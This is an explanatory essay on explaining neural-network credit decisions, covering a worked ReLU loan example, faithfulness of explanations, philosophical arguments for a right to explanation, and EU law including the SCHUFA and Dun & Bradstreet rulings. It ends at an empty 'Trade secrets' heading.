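# Explaining Neural Network Decisions: What Law and Ethics Demand and What Formal Methods Deliver

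## What a neural network decision is and why its reasons are hard to state

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to past examples. Lenders use such functions to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Employers use machine learning to choose whom to interview, and schools use it to detect cheating. People who get an unfavourable result often want to know why, and in a growing number of places the law entitles them to some kind of answer. The research field that tries to supply one is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its central difficulty is that an organisation can look up every number in its network and repeat the calculation for any applicant, but may still be unable to give her anything she would recognise as a reason.

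The problem is practical because banks already use neural networks in lending. The digital bank Nubank (2026) reported in June that it was using its network nuFormer in its largest credit segment in Brazil and would extend it to personal loans and to Mexico and Colombia.

### From features to a decision

A network takes in a list of numbers. Each number is a feature, meaning one component of the input, such as an income figure, a pixel or a word. The building block that processes them is the artificial neuron, which Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines as the function

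f(x1, …, xn) = ρ(w1x1 + … + wnxn − b).

The neuron multiplies each input by a weight w, adds up the results, subtracts a number b called the bias, and passes the total z through an activation function ρ. The most common choice for ρ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network arranges neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next, and a deep network has many layers. ReLU makes what a feature adds to the result depend on the values of the other features. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and one could read off what each feature adds.

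Training sets the weights and biases. The developer collects past cases whose outcomes are known, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and an algorithm looks for weights that make the gap between the network's outputs and the true outcomes small on average. It usually does this by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly, each time using a few randomly chosen cases. The developer then tests the network on cases held back from training. Each weight ends up with its value because that value helped to reduce the error, and no one writes down a reason for choosing it.

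For a loan applicant, the network's output is a score, typically an estimate of the probability that she will repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the rule that turns this score into a decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise refuse. Here x̃ stands for the applicant's features as the lender has recorded them, p̂ for the trained model and τ for a threshold. The records may contain errors and the model may estimate badly, but the threshold is the lender's choice, so part of the reason for any refusal lies outside the network. With the same network and the same facts, an applicant with an estimated 85% chance of repaying gets the loan if the threshold is 80% and is refused if it is 90%. Freiesleben and colleagues call the choice of threshold an ethical one, since it fixes how much risk of a wrong decision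 the lender will accept.

### The loan example

A network can be small enough to read by eye. To show that neural networks generalise logical circuits, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, drew the function (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3 both as a circuit and as a ReLU network. The three inputs could be facts about a person who wants a loan. Let x1 be 1 if she has a high income, x2 be 1 if she has spent over two years in her job, and x3 be 1 if she has a missed payment on record; each is 0 otherwise. The bank then approves anyone who has no missed payment, and also anyone who has both a high income and over two years in the job. As a network, the rule is

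score = 1 − max(0, x3 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)).

The inner neuron outputs 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1. The outer neuron outputs 1 only when there is a missed payment and the inner neuron outputs 0. The final subtraction turns that 1 into a score of 0. The score is always 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.5 converts it into a decision.

An applicant with a high income, a newer job and a missed payment has the input (1, 0, 1). The inner neuron gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, the outer one gives max(0, 1 − 0) = 1, and the score is 0, so the bank refuses her. Only eight inputs are possible, so a table can list the network's decision for each one.

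| High income (x1) | Over two years in job (x2) | Missed payment (x3) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| **1** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **refuse** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

If all eight inputs are equally likely, the bank refuses 3 applicants in 8. Real inputs would not be equally likely (probably fewer than half of applicants have missed a payment), but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

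### Why publishing the weights gives no reasons

Suppose the bank sent the refused applicant every weight and bias in its network, in order: 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, −1, −1. Together with the wiring diagram, this list describes the network completely, but she would learn nothing from it about her loan. One reason is that a weight has no fixed importance. For an applicant without a missed payment, the outer neuron outputs 0 whatever the inner one does, so the weights on income and time in the job don't affect her result. For other applicants, the same weights can matter a great deal.

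A patient reader can still work out the rule from eight numbers, but networks in lending are larger. *PDx* (2025) describes a credit-risk system for digital lending that includes what it calls a basic network, with 79,051 parameters (weights and biases). *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of networks at the financial company Revolut with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records and tested on credit scoring among other tasks. Their inputs are histories of card payments, transfers, taps in the app and messages received, and a very active customer can have tens of thousands of such events. Listing every case in a table would not help, because even thirty yes-or-no features would give over a billion rows.

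By contrast, a person can work out the score that the German credit bureau SCHUFA now uses by adding up the stated points for each of its twelve criteria. The total lies between 100 and 999. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, this version dates from 17 March 2026 and replaced one that drew on about 250 data points. Under SCHUFA's *Payment disruption criteria*, someone with no payment default gets 264 points. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. The age of the oldest bank contract earns 0 points in the first three months, 12 after a year, 23 at four years, 49 at ten and 69 from twenty years on.

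A person can use this table to understand and question her score, which she could not do with a billion weights. She can see that she loses 112 points for a default settled two years ago, and that waiting will help. She can also object that someone with no bank contract gets 18 points, more than someone whose contract is one year old. Because the table shows this, she can ask SCHUFA for its reason, which is that someone without an account cannot overdraw it.

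### Explaining one output

Nobody can read a large network in this way, so any explanation of its outputs has to be computed separately. An explanation computed after training, for a model that people cannot read directly, is called a post-hoc explanation. Kutyniok describes the task as starting from a trained network, without knowing how the training went, and finding which input features were crucial for a decision.

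A global explanation describes the model as a whole, such as how much income counts across all applicants. A local explanation concerns one output for one input. The two can differ. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that generally gives income half the weight, while credit history decides a particular case. An applicant who hears only the general figure will draw the wrong conclusion about why she was refused. But a developer looking for a flaw that affects thousands of people may learn little from any one case.

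A local explanation can also be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In the loan example, a letter telling the applicant that her income was too low would be false, even though it would read like many other refusal letters.

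A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the nonsensical highlighting would warn them off wrong answers, even though none of the explanations would show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model made the prediction.

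They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, and for which models or inputs, than require it to be perfectly faithful. An explanation loses something by simplifying, so somebody will always be able to find an input on which it fails. Their approach seems right, though it leaves open who decides what is enough. They also warn against exempting models that their makers call inherently interpretable, since that claim also needs checking.

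### Explaining and justifying

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model, even if the model misrepresents the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this point about networks that scientists train on natural phenomena. Even if a network predicts well and an explanation correctly reports what the network relies on, the phenomenon may not work the same way. The argument also applies to credit decisions. A true report that a network relied on a missed payment does not establish that missed payments lead to default, or that the applicant would have defaulted.

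An explanation can be entirely accurate without showing whether the decision was good. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition that separates an explanation, which describes how the system arrived at its prediction, from a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) treats a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was actually made.

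The new SCHUFA score shows the gap in practice, since it is about as readable as a score can be. The German consumer federation vzbv collected complaints about it from advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people in vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) could not find out why their rating had changed, while others knew the criterion and rejected it. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another, noting that an old credit card earns points, asked whether living on borrowed money for longer was supposed to be better. More detail about the calculation would not have answered either question. Advisers picked out these cases as striking, so they don't show how common such complaints are.

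Górski therefore concludes that consumers need justification above all. In his view, formulas and weights do not help an applicant, who should instead receive the facts of her case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them. He compares the bank to a judge, whom nobody expects to explain a ruling by describing how neurons fired. This is a persuasive objection to sending people lists of weights, but a less persuasive reason to do without the technical explanation, because a justification written without knowing what the network computed may defend a decision that the network reached on quite different grounds. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that a rational-sounding basis for an unjustifiable decision can discourage the recipient from contesting it. To justify its refusal honestly, a bank first has to find out what the refusal was based on.

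### Who owes the explanation, and to whom

The European Union's AI Act names most of the parties with a stake in the answer. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. A bank that buys a scoring network is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. The affected person is the one about whom the deployer takes the decision, and she may request an explanation from the deployer under the European Commission's *Article 86*. Regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, check whether systems comply with the rules, and courts settle disputes.

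Splitting responsibility between provider and deployer also makes decisions harder to explain. The applicant deals with the bank, but another company may know how the network works and may regard that knowledge as a trade secret. Górski notes that each organisation involved may be unaware of how the system works outside its own area of responsibility. The parties involved also want different things from an explanation. A provider's engineers look for faults they can fix, and can use technical output that an applicant would not understand. A regulator may care most about patterns across many decisions, while a court usually considers a single refusal.

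### What one can ask about a refusal

The applicant with the input (1, 0, 1) might put her question to the bank in at least three ways.

- Which facts about me settled the outcome, so that the rest made no difference?
- How much did each fact count?
- What change would have reversed the decision?

All of these are ways of asking "why?" in ordinary speech, but they are separate mathematical problems. The answer to one is a set of features, to another a number for each feature, and to the last a different input. Researchers have developed separate methods for them, and a correct answer to one does not necessarily answer another.

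None of the three addresses whether the bank was right to refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contesting. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a different one, while an applicant who contests it believes that she would have repaid and needs evidence of a mistake. If the missed payment on her record belongs to another customer with the same name, a perfectly faithful explanation will show that the network used it. She will then know where to look, but she will still have to show that the record is wrong.

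## Deciding what the explanation is for

What counts as a good explanation depends on its purpose. If the missed payment on the refused applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, she needs to know that the bank relied on it. If the record is correct, she may care more about how to qualify next year. A regulator looking at the same refusal may want to know whether the bank turns down women more often than men. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to copy a Lego model and so needs to hear how its maker built it.

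Philosophers have defended several overlapping grounds for a duty to explain. These grounds require explanations with different content, and an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

### Correcting a mistake

An organisation's decision that seriously affects someone should be open to correction if it rests on a factual error or a misapplied rule. Often only the person affected knows that a fact is wrong, but she cannot point this out unless she knows which facts the organisation used and what rule it applied to them. The organisation therefore owes her that information, at least where supplying it is a small burden.

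Knowing the general rule is sometimes enough to correct a mistaken decision. In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used an automated system to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had rightly claimed benefits. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, notes that once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing in detail how the system had calculated theirs. They could do so because they already knew what they had earned and when.

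Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of a problem could replace an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same evidence would have done nothing, because they would not have known that the test was open to objection. To contest a decision, people also need to know why the organisation thinks a feature matters.

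### Planning under known rules

Vredenburgh bases her case for a right to explanation on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. It covers representing one's interests to decision-makers, working out how to meet their rules, and challenging their mistakes. She adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only tolerable burdens.

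She argues that explanation passes this test in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. These institutions control goods such as credit and work, so they are fair and legitimate only if people can adapt to their rules and correct the institutions' mistakes. People can do neither without knowing the rules. She uses Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* as a cautionary example. He never learns what he is accused of, so he could not have avoided his arrest and cannot defend himself.

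To help someone plan, an explanation has to cover what will affect future decisions. Vredenburgh asks for the relevant rule and causal knowledge about people in general, such as which habits make borrowers more likely to repay. This differs from an account of how the network computed one score. The refused applicant would learn that she lacks only time in her job, so she can stay in it and apply again after two years, provided the bank keeps the rule.

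Vredenburgh takes seriously the concern that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, while most people could not use a detailed one, and tailoring an explanation to each person would cost the organisation too much. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, along with experts who help people use it free of charge. For a neural network, the description may come from a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs.

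The loan example shows that a mostly accurate summary can hide the one step open to an applicant. The rule "we refuse anyone with a missed payment" matches the network on seven of the eight possible inputs and correctly predicts this applicant's refusal. But it is wrong on (1, 1, 1), the input she would have if she stayed in her job, so it hides the fact that staying would get her the loan.

Vredenburgh accepts that some very complex systems can be summarized only in abstract and slightly inaccurate terms. She would prohibit such a system if it distributes serious harms or entitlements and leaves people no chance to learn how to meet its rules. She would allow more abstraction where an institution distributes benefits and no single decision matters as much.

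### Holding power to account

Lazar is concerned less with the interests of any one applicant than with power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Those who hold power govern when they set, carry out and enforce the norms of an institution. His argument has three premises:

- Governing power is acceptable, in all but exceptional cases, only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it.
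- They meet that standard only if reasonably competent citizens can find out that they do.
- Citizens cannot find out unless the powerful can explain how they decide.

Critics are most likely to doubt the second premise, which Lazar supports with a hypothetical case. A town uses a computer to pick 100 new litter constables at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders a resident to pick up rubbish he did not drop. Even if the computer chose the stranger, she cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

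On Lazar's account, an organisation owes explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person who received the decision. It need not explain every refusal, but it must be able to explain any refusal if asked. It would have to disclose the rules it applies, the data behind the model, who made the important choices and who authorised them, but not the network's inner workings. Lazar also wants to know how robust a decision is, including whether a small change in the data would have reversed it and whether the developer chose arbitrarily among several equally accurate models, some of which would have approved the applicant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) builds on his argument and treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy but, like Lazar, does not require that people be able to dissect every output.

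The argument is strongest for the state and weaker for one bank among many, because a refused applicant can try another lender and nobody elected the bank. Vredenburgh's argument applies better to the bank, since it depends on whether people can realistically do without credit.

### Detecting discrimination

A lender should not treat people worse because of their race or sex. A network can do this even when neither is a feature, because other features can stand in for them. A person who sees only her own refusal can rarely tell whether it is part of a pattern. These premises support demanding an explanation that covers many people at once.

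Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank, all with a high income and a missed payment. The network approves only those who have been in their job for over two years, which is 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Every refused applicant gets the same true explanation, that they missed a payment and have been in their job for two years or less. The gap between men and women is visible only when someone compares the approval totals.

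Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb that US regulators use for hiring, under which a procedure is suspect if it selects a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. Here the women's rate is 67% of the men's. That is a good reason to ask the bank why it counts time in the job at all, though it does not prove discrimination.

Lazar suggests another test, which compares two people who are alike in every relevant respect but differ in race. He warns that networks are good at inferring race from other features. Changing only the recorded race may therefore leave the decision the same, even if the network discriminates. An explanation for this purpose needs to include the approval rates for each group, the features that produce the gap, and the lender's reason for using those features.

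### Respect for persons

Another argument does not depend on the explanation being useful. People act for reasons and can judge the reasons others give them. An organisation that makes a serious decision about someone, and cannot or will not tell her why, fails to treat her as someone who can do this. It therefore owes her an explanation even if the decision was correct and she can do nothing about it.

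Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., made a complaint of this sort after the city fired colleagues based on scores from a model called IMPACT. Vredenburgh reports that Bax asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure the evaluator could not explain. Lazar makes the related point that people do not have equal relations with others if they cannot tell whether those others are treating them as equals.

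Respecting a person requires giving her the true reason in words she can follow and being prepared to listen to her reply. A comforting but false explanation is disrespectful even if it satisfies her. But respect does not determine how much detail she should get, so it is less helpful than the other grounds when choosing a technical method.

### Reasons that only sound right

People are likely to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, whose work informs part of Lazar's account of opacity, warned against this in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish a model that nobody can describe from one whose rules are clear but strange. A good description makes a model less inscrutable, but it does not show why the model has those rules or whether they are justified. Organisations value machine learning partly because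 it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so intuition is a poor way to judge those patterns.

Intuition can mislead us about whether a scoring practice makes sense. Checking applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, as some employers do, sounds sensible, but Vredenburgh doubts that the scores are a good sign of it. She adds that a rejected applicant is unlikely even to know what the employer took her score to indicate. SCHUFA's generosity to people with no bank contract sounds perverse, but there is a reason for it.

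Selbst and Barocas therefore look beyond the model to the process that produced it. The bank may truthfully say that it refused the applicant because of a missed payment and a newer job. To defend the rule, it would also have to show that people like her have defaulted more often, and explain why it set the threshold at two years rather than one.

### Are human decisions any clearer?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics ask more of machines than of people. A judge or loan officer can give reasons, but may construct them afterwards and leave out the hunches and prejudices that drove the decision. Appeal courts do not inspect a judge's brain, and they are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. (Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that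 people only think they understand human decisions better.)

Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation. They think it should require the same for a machine's decision as we require for a person's, which is a statement of the main factors and how they were weighed. They fear that asking for more could keep accurate systems out of the fields that would gain most from them.

However, a list of the factors behind a decision can miss the fault. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Its stability system pushed the nose down because it registered too steep a climb. That explanation is true, but it leaves out the design flaw. The system relied on a single sensor, and that sensor was faulty. Engineers can look for such flaws in a machine and redesign it, which they cannot do with a brain. So if decisions should be as transparent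 as practicable, machines will often have to meet a higher standard than people.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer than that of AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so we have long experience of how they fail. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data, and may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Lazar adds that institutions can explain human decisions without reading minds, by recording the procedure, the evidence and who decided. In a later paper, Zerilli himself considers when an explanation should go deeper than everyday reasons, though he thinks such reasons will often suffice if they track what the system does.

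The double-standard objection succeeds against sending the applicant an account of the network's internal workings, but it does not excuse the bank from checking that its stated reasons are true. The bank can run the network again with only her time in the job changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. When a check is this easy, it seems fair to require it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

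Lazar discusses an objection from the ethicist Alex John London, who argues that accuracy can matter more than explanation. London draws on medical cases such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium, which steadies mood for reasons they are still not sure of. Plausible explanations have even done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

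Lazar answers that medicine has safeguards that other fields often lack. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the same result. By contrast, when a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts he will be rearrested, nobody will learn what he would have done if released.

Lending lies somewhere in between. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them, so the comparison with medicine is closer here than in Lazar's example. But the bank's interests only partly match the applicant's, since the bank may lose little when it refuses a reliable borrower, while the borrower loses a great deal.

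Accuracy on past cases can mislead. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Someone had to see what the model had learned to know when to trust it.

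Opinion is divided even within medicine. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions. In lending, accuracy alone would not fully meet the demand for explanations, since a network that is right about 99 applicants in 100 could still refuse the other one because of a stranger's missed payment.

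### Gaming the rules

If businesses knew exactly how a search engine ranked them, they could manipulate their ranking without improving what they offer. Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified for this reason. He proposes that, in such cases, organisations could explain their systems in confidence to the public's representatives, as armed forces do. This would preserve accountability, but the refused applicant still could not check her record or plan her next application.

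Vredenburgh replies that explanations should tell people which factors cause the desired outcome, rather than merely indicate it, so that they have a reason to pursue those factors. A ranking that counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, for example, might lead universities to build gyms without making students any better off. If staying in a job makes people more able to repay, an applicant who stays to satisfy the bank also becomes a better borrower. But if long service is only a sign that people were already careful, applicants can meet the condition without becoming better borrowers, and the network's predictions will get worse.

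The risk of gaming also varies by feature. A loan applicant cannot change a correctly recorded missed payment. She might overstate her income, but the bank can verify it. Gaming is a better reason to keep a fraud detector secret than to withhold the grounds for refusing a loan.

### Who should do the checking

In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) fear that a right to an explanation will encourage a "transparency fallacy". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they describe this as an illusion of remedy, because people receive information but then have to find the fault and fight the organisation themselves. According to a University of Edinburgh summary (2019) of a talk by Edwards, privacy law has already tried giving people notice and choice, with poor results. The summary also raises the question of whether remedies for individuals suit harms to groups. For example, no refused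 woman could have found the gap between 60 men and 40 women from her own letter. The alternatives that Edwards and Veale favour include data protection impact assessments and certification, which both put the work on organisations and specialists.

Vredenburgh proposes free experts to lighten the same burden. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. Before that, a caseworker could have told them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many such cases may also spot a pattern. Audits can miss individual errors. Auditors reviewing 100,000 loan decisions might find a gap between men and women but not discover that one applicant's record includes a missed payment by someone else with the same name. Individual explanations and audits catch different faults, so neither can replace the other.

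Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that no such right exists in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. MINT (2025), a research group both are affiliated with, summarises their objection as the claim that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh concedes some of this. She says that an explanation is of little use without an appeals process, and that it matters less where lenders use different criteria and a person refused by one may meet another's. She adds that the better reform is sometimes to create more routes to a scarce good.

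Karlan and Kugelberg make a good case against using one standard explanation for every decision, because different reasons for explaining a decision call for different content and audiences. Their case looks weaker when a bank refuses credit, because the bank already holds the facts it recorded about the applicant and could easily send them to her.

### Matching content to purpose

A reader can judge an explanation by deciding what it is for and then looking for the corresponding content.

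| Purpose | Who needs it | What the explanation has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake | The affected person | The recorded facts used, the rule applied to them, and why those facts are supposed to matter |
| Planning | The affected person and future applicants | The rule as it applies to someone in her position, the changes within her reach, and whether they improve the outcome the rule is meant to predict |
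| Holding power to account | The public, its representatives and courts | The rules and data, evidence that the rules are sound, how easily the result could have differed, and who made and authorised the choices |
| Detecting discrimination | Regulators and auditors | Results for each group, the features that produce any gap, and the reason for using them |
| Respect for persons | The affected person | The true main reasons in plain words, and someone who will answer her reply |

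## Finding what European law requires

Up to three European Union laws entitle a refused loan applicant to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions about people in every field. The AI Act covers uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers loans to consumers. A bank should check the GDPR first, partly because the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

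### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In lending, the controller is usually the bank, which is also the deployer. A credit bureau is the controller for the scores it calculates.

The bank must determine whether Article 22 covers its decision. That article gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, appears in Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs in which the legislators set out their reasons for the GDPR. A controller may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When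 the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, this means that no person takes a relevant step in the decision. If a loan officer signs whatever the network recommends, the decision would probably still be solely automated.

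If Article 22 covers the decision, the bank must also give the applicant information under three other articles. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, such as a credit bureau. Under both, the bank must inform her without being asked. Article 15 lets her request the information later, and the bank normally has a month to answer. All three entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the decision's significance and likely consequences for her. Article 12 requires the bank to give this information concisely and in plain language.

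### The dispute over a right to explanation

The word "explanation" appears in none of these articles, only in recital 71, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR required only a global explanation of the system and gave no right to a local explanation of an individual decision. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide information when it obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they argued that it also required only a global explanation. They also pointed out that the legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it out.

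Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information about the logic is meaningful only if a person can use it to exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision. In their view this amounted to a right to explanation, whatever the law called it. They also doubted that anyone could separate global from local explanations, since someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can infer why it gave its result.

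The loan network supports them, since anyone who knows its rule and the input (1, 0, 1) can see why the bank refused. For a large network, however, the applicant might learn from a readable global explanation only that the bank considers income, employment and payment history, not which of the three had counted against her. It therefore mattered a great deal which reading the courts would adopt.

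### When a score counts as a decision

Both sides assumed that somebody had made an automated decision, but when a bank buys a score from a credit bureau, it may be unclear who made it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, arose from a case in which a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

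SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about OQ. If that were right, nobody would have owed her an explanation of her score, since the lender did not know how the score had been calculated.

The Court of Justice closed this gap. It held that Article 22 requires a decision, that the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and that it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA had automated. They found the effect significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A bureau's score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

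SCHUFA could therefore owe the information in Article 15 directly to the people it scored. It also had to qualify for an exception in Article 22, because the Court of Justice treated that article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German law on scoring provided a valid exception, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

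The ruling does not settle how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. Refusing almost all applicants with poor scores is enough, but a bank that treats the score as one factor among several, and regularly departs from it, may fall outside the article. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) called the ruling groundbreaking for AI-based decisions generally. The court's reasoning does seem to extend beyond lending, since a recruiter who interviews only the candidates that a purchased system ranks highly is in much the same position as OQ's lender.

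### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency had sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken Article 15. The agency supplied nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to enforce it because it considered that the agency had done enough.

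In the loan example, the network's weights on income, time in the job and missed payment are all 1, so the bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that it weights all three equally. That explanation would not tell her that her income made no difference to her result.

The information that Dun & Bradstreet sent CK indicated very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal. When she challenged the city's decision, a Vienna court asked an expert what she would need to make sense of the contradiction. The expert said she would need at least the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

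The Court of Justice instead held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Selbst and Powles had defended essentially the same reading. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must give this explanation even when the system is complex.

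Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, adds "and how they have been used". The release is not binding, but the addition fits the judges' reasoning, since nobody can contest a result with only a list of data.

The judges also suggested a way of meeting the standard. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the bank can read this off the table of eight inputs:

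- With over two years in her job, the applicant would have got the loan.
- Without the missed payment, she would also have got it.
- With a low income, she would still have been refused.

These statements are counterfactuals, and computing them for a large network is harder. The judges offered them as one possibility, so a controller might also comply by naming the facts that determined the outcome or by ranking the factors.

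The judges required the explanation to be faithful by referring to the procedure "actually applied", but they gave CK limited means of testing whether it was. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check the agency's account, but the ruling does not adopt the expert's list. She can use the general right of access in Article 15 to check the recorded facts about herself. The agency must also explain why the score it sent her differed from the one it gave the phone company. For anything further, she may have to rely on an authority or court to examine the system.

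### Trade secrets

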